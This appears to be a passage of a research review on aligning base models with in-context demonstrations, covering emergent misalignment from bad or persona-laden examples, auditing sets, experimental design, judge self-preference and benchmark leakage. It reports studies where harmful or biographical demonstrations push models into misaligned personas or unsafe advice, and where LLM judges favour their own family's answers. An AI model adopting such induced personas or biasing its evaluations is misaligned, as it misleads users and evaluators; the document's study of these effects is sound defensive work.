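The template may matter more here than for ordinary quality scores, which barely moved when Huang and colleagues changed the template. In one test, financial demonstrations under Markdown headings led to 57.1% misaligned responses. On the same 35 questions, the rate was only 4.8% when bad answers from the same dataset appeared as the assistant's earlier turns in a real chat. The final message may have been worded differently, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

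### Which models and which examples

The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned responses 10.9% of the time after financial demonstrations, and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 responses from each of these models in each condition, too few to rule out a true rate as high as about 9%.

Adding examples didn't have the effect the formula predicts. For Gemini, the rate was 40.6% with two financial demonstrations, 39.7% with eight and 7.8% with 64. Refusals became more common in the longer prompts, which the formula doesn't account for. These figures come from a single sequence of examples, so the decline may be due to the particular examples added later. Even so, a short prompt is clearly no protection, and most in-context alignment sets are short.

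Examples can change behaviour beyond their own subject even when they contain no dangerous advice. When Liu and colleagues used statements of false beliefs, the gap between demonstrations and documents was still 16.4 points for Gemini. This matters for model-generated sets, which often contain factual errors. However, all the demonstrations in that test were false, so the result doesn't show what one mistake would do in an otherwise accurate set.

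In one test, about a quarter of the documents retrieved for financial questions were harmful. When the prompt told Gemini to follow their pattern, 18.8% of its answers to those questions were unsafe. Only 2.7% of its responses to the 64 general questions were misaligned, a rate that wasn't statistically different from the one with a neutral prompt. This suggests that a few bad examples among good ones may mainly cause harmful answers on their own subject.

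These differences suggest why Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in context, since they used insecure code, which may be a weak trigger. In a comment on *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, one reader reports that fine-tuned Llama models show clear emergent misalignment only with other data, such as risky financial advice. The subject matters in prompts too. In a small test of Gemini, bad medical advice led to misalignment in 4.7% of scored responses, against 40.0% for bad financial advice. The choice of model could also explain the null result. Nobody seems to have run the original examples and the newer ones on the same models to settle the question.

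The prompting experiments also used trained assistants, and the forum post lists testing base models as future work. Base models may well be more vulnerable, because they have no trained assistant character for bad examples to overcome. Fine-tuning results provide some indirect evidence. After training on insecure code, base models gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time when the template called the speaker "Assistant", but only 5.6% when it used "User_2". A seemingly trivial label in the template can determine which character a base model continues.

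### Harmless facts that add up to a person

Examples can imply a bad character even when each one is harmless. In the forum post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favorite music. The answers were true, apolitical and written in the first person.

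After about six of these facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time when asked for details such as its name and year of birth. On five unrelated questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The post also gives a range of 20 to 30 for the prompt with 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona had little effect on the answers to many questions about AI and society.

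The size of the effect depended on both the model and the character. With the facts about Hitler, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. But when the facts were about the killer robot from the first *Terminator* film, GPT-4.1 took on the evil persona about 44% of the time after one example, while Llama did so only about 30% of the time after 32 examples.

Other sets of facts caused essentially no change. Berczi and colleagues tried up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, all of which had changed models' behavior in earlier fine-tuning experiments. They suggest that facts in a prompt change behavior only if they point to a coherent character that the model knows well from its training text. A list of dishes doesn't describe anyone in particular. Three examples are enough for URIAL, perhaps partly because they show a familiar character, a polite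 assistant that writes numbered lists.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method for 15 historical personas, such as Darwin, and measured how strongly the model's internal activity marked false statements as true. With biographical facts as examples, the activity marked falsehoods the person would have believed as true slightly more strongly than falsehoods the person would have rejected. Neutral facts and facts mixed from several people's lives did not have this effect.

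The shift was small, and the model still mostly represented the person's false beliefs as false. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment changed these representations much more. The measurements may partly track how plausible a statement sounds, but they fit with what a reader saw when trying to replicate the forum post's results. Llama often wrote that someone seemed to be building a profile of a person, then guessed at that person's views. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that the effect is "largely role-play".

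For a builder, this is little comfort, because bad advice is just as harmful when the model is playing a part.

Mixing in ordinary assistant answers slowed the change of persona, but it doesn't always solve the problem. Berczi and colleagues put formatting tags around the facts about Hitler and left an equal number of ordinary answers untagged. Llama then nearly always took on the persona when a new question had tags, and stayed closer to a normal assistant when it didn't. A set that combines published and model-generated examples could have a milder version of this problem if the two kinds use different layouts. If every refusal has one layout and every ordinary answer another, the model may refuse less reliably when a harmful request arrives in the layout of the ordinary answers.

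### Traces of the character behind an answer

The content of an answer may also carry information that a human reader can't see. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) told two fairly small models to act as either a safe or an unsafe assistant, had them give advice, and then asked them nonsense yes-or-no questions. Radmard chose the questions whose answers best distinguished the two personas and put those questions and answers in a new prompt, without the original instructions or advice. In most cases, the unsafe persona's answers made unsafe advice more likely than random answers to the same questions did.

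This is weak evidence that such traces would matter in practice. Radmard measured the probability of prewritten answers rather than what the models would write, and picked the questions to make the effect as large as possible. For one model, the effect reversed when it answered the nonsense questions without the instructions.

Betley and colleagues found a related effect in fine-tuning. They told a model to be evil, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another model on the sequences with that instruction removed. The second model gave misaligned answers when the test questions had a format similar to the training data. However, some of the numbers had sinister associations, so a careful reader might have noticed them.

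### Auditing a set for the character it implies

These experiments vary what the examples contain, how the prompt presents them, and which character a model was playing when it wrote them. None compares human-written examples with model-generated ones, so they give no reason to think either kind is safer, and both kinds need the same checks.

The first check is to read the whole set, queries as well as responses, and ask who would plausibly give all of these answers. The queries matter because a villain's speech implies little about the assistant if the user requested it for a play, but a lot if the user asked for advice. With retrieval, the builder would also need to read the examples that the search program tends to select together, since several careless answers on one subject could end up in the same prompt.

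A record of where each example came from helps with this check. Published answers sometimes come from collections of deliberately bad ones, including the datasets that Liu and colleagues used. A builder who copies such an answer without its label ends up using it as a demonstration of good behaviour. For model-generated answers, the record should include the full prompt that produced them, especially any character the model was told to play.

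Besides reading the examples, the builder has to run the finished prompt on ordinary questions about subjects they don't cover, because individually harmless facts can together induce a persona. Refusal tests can miss this problem. Evans reports that the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. Just-eval-instruct can miss it too, because it scores safety only on its harmful or adversarial items.

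The test needs many answers because misaligned ones may be rare. If 2% of answers are misaligned, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Some of the test questions should resemble the examples in layout or subject. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on data related to coding, gave more misaligned answers when the test prompt also contained anything related to coding. The experiment with tagged facts suggests that prompted models may behave the same way. The builder should also repeat the test whenever the model or template changes, since the same eight answers had no effect in one frame and a large effect in another.

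## How to compare two demonstration sets fairly

After auditing two sets, a builder still has to test which one leads to better answers. Comparisons of a human-written set with a model-generated one often change the queries, answers, length and topics at once, so it's unclear which change caused a difference in scores. A *crossed design* separates the effect of the queries from that of the answers by testing every combination of query source and answer source.

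### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to compare published queries with generated ones, and human answers with a model's. That gives four combinations, or cells, because each kind of query gets human answers in one cell and a model's answers in another. For household stains, the published query might be the forum question about candle wax, and the generated one might be a model's question about ink.

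The sets should have the same number of examples, the same topics and answers of about the same length. The rules, template and decoding settings should stay fixed. The same people should answer both the published and the generated queries. If the published queries kept their old forum answers while new writers answered the generated ones, a difference in results could come from the writers rather than the queries.

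The researcher then builds five sets for each cell, each with different examples, and tests them all on the same questions. The scores below are invented and are out of 10.

| Queries | Answers | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Human | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.40 |
| Published | Model | 6.5 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.80 |
| Generated | Human | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.40 |
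| Generated | Model | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.60 |

A *main effect* is the average effect of changing one source:

- Model instead of human answers: [(6.80 − 6.40) + (6.60 − 6.40)] / 2 = 0.30
- Generated instead of published queries: [(6.40 − 6.40) + (6.60 − 6.80)] / 2 = −0.10

The *interaction* is how much the effect of the answers depends on the queries. The model's answers add 0.40 points with published queries but only 0.20 with generated ones, so the interaction is (6.60 − 6.40) − (6.80 − 6.40) = −0.20.

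Suppose the researcher had built only one set of each kind. A published set with human answers would score 0.5 points higher than a wholly generated set using the Set 1 column, but 0.8 points lower using the Set 2 column. The averages differ by only 0.2 points.

Scores within a cell have a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the difference between two random sets from the same cell has a standard deviation of about 0.42 (0.30 × √2). That is larger than any of the three effects. Even with 20 sets, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 0.02 to 0.58 for the answers, −0.38 to 0.18 for the queries, and −0.76 to 0.36 for the interaction. The experiment gives some evidence that the model's answers help, but very little about the effect of the queries or the interaction.

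More test questions won't solve this problem. If a cell has m sets and each answers n questions, the variance of the cell's average is roughly

σ_set² / m + σ_answer² / (mn)

where σ_set measures how much the sets really differ and σ_answer the remaining variation between answers. With a single set, the first term stays the same however large n is. Narrowing the interval for a main effect to ±0.10 would take about 35 sets per cell. Using the same queries in the human and model cells would reduce that number, since differences between queries would partly cancel out.

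A regression can handle all of this at once:

score = β₀ + β_A·A + β_Q·Q + β_AQ·A·Q + u_set + u_question + u_judge + error

A is +½ for model-written answers and −½ for human-written ones, and Q is +½ for generated queries and −½ for published ones. With this coding, β_A and β_Q are the main effects and β_AQ is the interaction. The u terms allow for unusually good sets, easy questions and generous judges.

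### How much real sets vary

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, measured how much results vary between demonstration sets on tasks with known answers. In one test, Llama 3-8B sorted questions into six types, with one random example of each type in its prompt. The researchers tried 1,000 random sets for each test question. For 64.4% of the questions, nearly every set led to the right answer. For another 22.1%, only about half of the sets did (48.8%).

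Some of these swings cancel out over a whole benchmark, and classifying questions is a much narrower task than acting as an assistant, for which there is less evidence. Zhao and colleagues drew five random sets for each prompt size, which is a reasonable minimum, but Lin and colleagues tried only one alternative to URIAL's examples.

### Judges that favor their own family

A judge that favors the style of its own model family can raise scores only in the cells with model-written answers, so this bias would inflate the measured effect of those answers.

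Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this bias in eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 medical questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

D = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

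If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and its own author ranks it third, D is 2. Because they all rank the same answer, its quality cancels out.

All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, and showing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 0.09 places, so hiding the names is not enough to prevent it.

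A demonstration set usually raises a slightly different problem, because the judge scores a base model that has imitated another model from the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied families rather than individual models. Judges from four older open families compared pairs of answers, but never answers they had written themselves. Answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family as the model that wrote them than from the other judges. The difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the families.

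They also showed how easily a researcher can get this measurement wrong. The support that judge family j gives to answers from family c is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c reflects the quality of the answers and γ_jc is the extra support from that particular pairing. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for others mixes the two. On that measure, Qwen looked very biased and Yi almost unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removes b_c and leaves only the interaction.

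Familiarity may explain much of the bias. On average, the judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text. When the researchers controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges scored selections of story elements rather than prose. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, self-preference was 0.003 points. But telling a judge that a selection was its own, whether or not that was true,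 raised the score by about 0.4 points compared with attributing it to another model.

The findings are consistent with each other if judges respond mostly to style. That would be a problem for in-context alignment, because models pick up style from demonstrations more easily than anything else.

However, some apparent self-preference is just uncertainty. Chae and colleagues cite research that attributes almost 90% of it to judges' difficulty with hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking for this by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

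The closest evidence on imitation comes from fine-tuning. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained base models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B, then used the same three models as judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives the model trained on its answers a win rate of 60%, and Gemini gives the same model 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. The leakage score averages this excess with the corresponding one for the model trained on Gemini's answers.

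Leakage averaged 27.9% for a Qwen model in the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini, but was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. It increased with the share of training data that came from the judge's model, and was highest in the smallest trained models. A few demonstrations may pass on less of a model's style than 30,000 training examples do, but the bias could remain.

A fair comparison uses judges from several model families, leaves out any family that wrote or restyled the examples, and reports each judge's results separately. If a related judge is unavoidable, the statistical model in *Play Favorites* (2025) can estimate self-bias and family bias separately from quality.

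Each judge should also see every pair in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order did. If a judge picked its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of position, its verdict would change with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means that position is affecting the verdict.

### Length

Judges still favor longer answers. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight, even after they accounted for which model wrote it.

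Matching the length of the examples helps, but two sets of equal length can still lead to answers of different lengths. Researchers should report answer lengths and give results with and without a length correction, such as AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. The correction can remove a real benefit, since a fuller answer is sometimes better.

### Text the model has already seen

A base model's pretraining data may include the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them continue past the answer. A test item counted as leaked if the model wrote the whole question and its reference answer word for word when neither was in the prompt.

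| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) items leaked | 96.3% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) items leaked | 85.4% | 0% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 85.2 | 78.0 |
| Average with no credit for leaked items | 68.6 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first to last among the four models when it got no credit for leaked items. It even reproduced a typo from one coding problem.

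All 20 benchmarks have reference answers, so these results don't show how much of MT-Bench or AlpacaEval the models remember. But having seen a test in training can also raise scores on longer written answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a maths test. The models' scores on written solutions rose with the number of copies and the size of the model.

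Leaked benchmark questions can distort the comparison even if the researcher uses one model throughout, so that both demonstration sets benefit. If the model has already memorized good answers, a better set can improve on them only a little. A set formatted like the benchmark might also lead the model to reproduce more of those answers.

Published demonstrations can also leak into training data. URIAL's examples have been online since 2023, so newer base models may have been trained on them, which could give those examples an advantage over freshly generated ones. A simple test is to put two of the three examples in the prompt and let the model continue. If it reproduces the third example word for word, it was almost certainly trained on the set. If it doesn't, the published examples may still have an advantage, because a model can benefit from training text it can't reproduce.

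According to *Excess Separability* (2026), searching the training text for test items misses paraphrased items, which still inflate scores, and is possible only when the developer publishes that text. The safest remedy is to write new test questions after the model's release. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which includes a checklist for benchmarks, also recommends holding some items back for later tests.

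### Test questions among the examples

Demonstrations can include test questions, even if the model was never trained on them. Just-eval-instruct takes 42% of its items from AlpacaEval and 30% from LIMA, and AlpacaEval draws on Self-Instruct and Open Assistant. Someone who retrieves demonstrations from Open Assistant and tests on just-eval-instruct could therefore put a test question and its answer in the prompt.

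Generated queries need the same check, because the model that writes them may have memorized benchmark questions. The researcher should read the queries closest in meaning to each test question to catch paraphrases as well as copies.

### Equal effort in choosing the sets

Choosing examples by their benchmark scores, as in a greedy search, tends to inflate the winner's score. This bias, called the winner's curse, is especially unfair if it affects only one side of a comparison. With the standard deviation of 0.30 from the worked example, the best of five sets would be expected to score about 0.35 points above its cell's average. Comparing the best generated set with a typical published one would therefore create a difference through selection alone that is larger than the real effect of 0.30.

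Both sources should get the same number of candidates and the same selection method, with separate questions for the final scores.

### Checking the judge against people

Lin and colleagues had people check just-eval-instruct in two ways. Annotators approved 94.1% of the GPT-4 explanations they were shown, and people's choices between pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time.

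These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the judge can detect small differences between demonstration sets. The published pairs compare URIAL only with trained models, never with another set of examples. In each comparison, people picked a winner for only about 25 to 29 of the 100 items and called the rest ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have agreed with them on most items. The judge can also give a sensible explanation for a score that is a point too high.

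Lin and colleagues don't report how many annotators took part or how often they agreed. The check on explanations covers only GPT-4, but ChatGPT scored the safety items.

Awuni and colleagues give more detail about their human check, and the results are less flattering. Two annotators agreed on 66.5% of 400 pairs. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

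Chance alone would produce about 35% agreement, so κ = (0.665 − 0.353) / (1 − 0.353) ≈ 0.48, which is only moderate. On the 266 pairs where the annotators agreed, the LLM judges matched them 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

In a crossed design, at least two people should rate a random sample of answers from every cell without knowing each answer's source. Comparing the effects they find with those the judge finds is important because a judge can agree with people on most answers and still overrate one cell by the few tenths of a point that decide the comparison.

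### What to measure besides average quality

Two sets with the same average can produce very different assistants. The researcher should also measure:

- **Variety.** Generate several answers to each question with some randomness, and compare their ideas as well as their wording. Self-Sim covers only the wording.
- **Later turns.** Test conversations with several follow-ups. In Ansari and colleagues' simulated consultations, the judges ranked Qwen3.5-122B first of eight models after two turns and last after eight.
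- **Refusals of harmful and harmless requests.** Report these separately. A set that makes the model refuse 98% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones may be worse than one with rates of 95% and 4%. The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous, such as a request for a murder mystery plot.
- **Unrelated questions.** Count the harmful answers on subjects that none of the examples cover, instead of averaging them with the rest.

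The researcher should choose the most important measure before seeing the results. With this many measures and several judges, at least one result will probably favor one set or the other by chance.

### What to release

To repeat the test, other people need the exact prompts, including the rules, template and order of the examples. They also need the model versions, decoding settings, test questions, answers, judge prompts and every verdict. Awuni and colleagues have prepared such an archive, with all 9,312 judgments and the human ratings.

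The release should include the sets that did badly and say how many candidates the researcher tried. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a reported set is typical or just the luckiest of a hundred.

Each example also needs its own record of provenance. An invented one might look like this:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Query | Forum user, posted in 2019, spelling corrected by the researcher |
| Response | Second forum user, then restyled by a named version of a model |
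| Restyling prompt | Full text, with the original response |
| Selection | Drawn at random from 200 pairs about household stains |
| Earlier publication | Query and original response online since 2019, restyled version new |
| Checks | Two people confirmed the advice and found no close match in the test questions |

Future models may train on test questions that a researcher releases. The researcher can therefore publish one group of questions for others to reuse and keep a second group private for testing later models.
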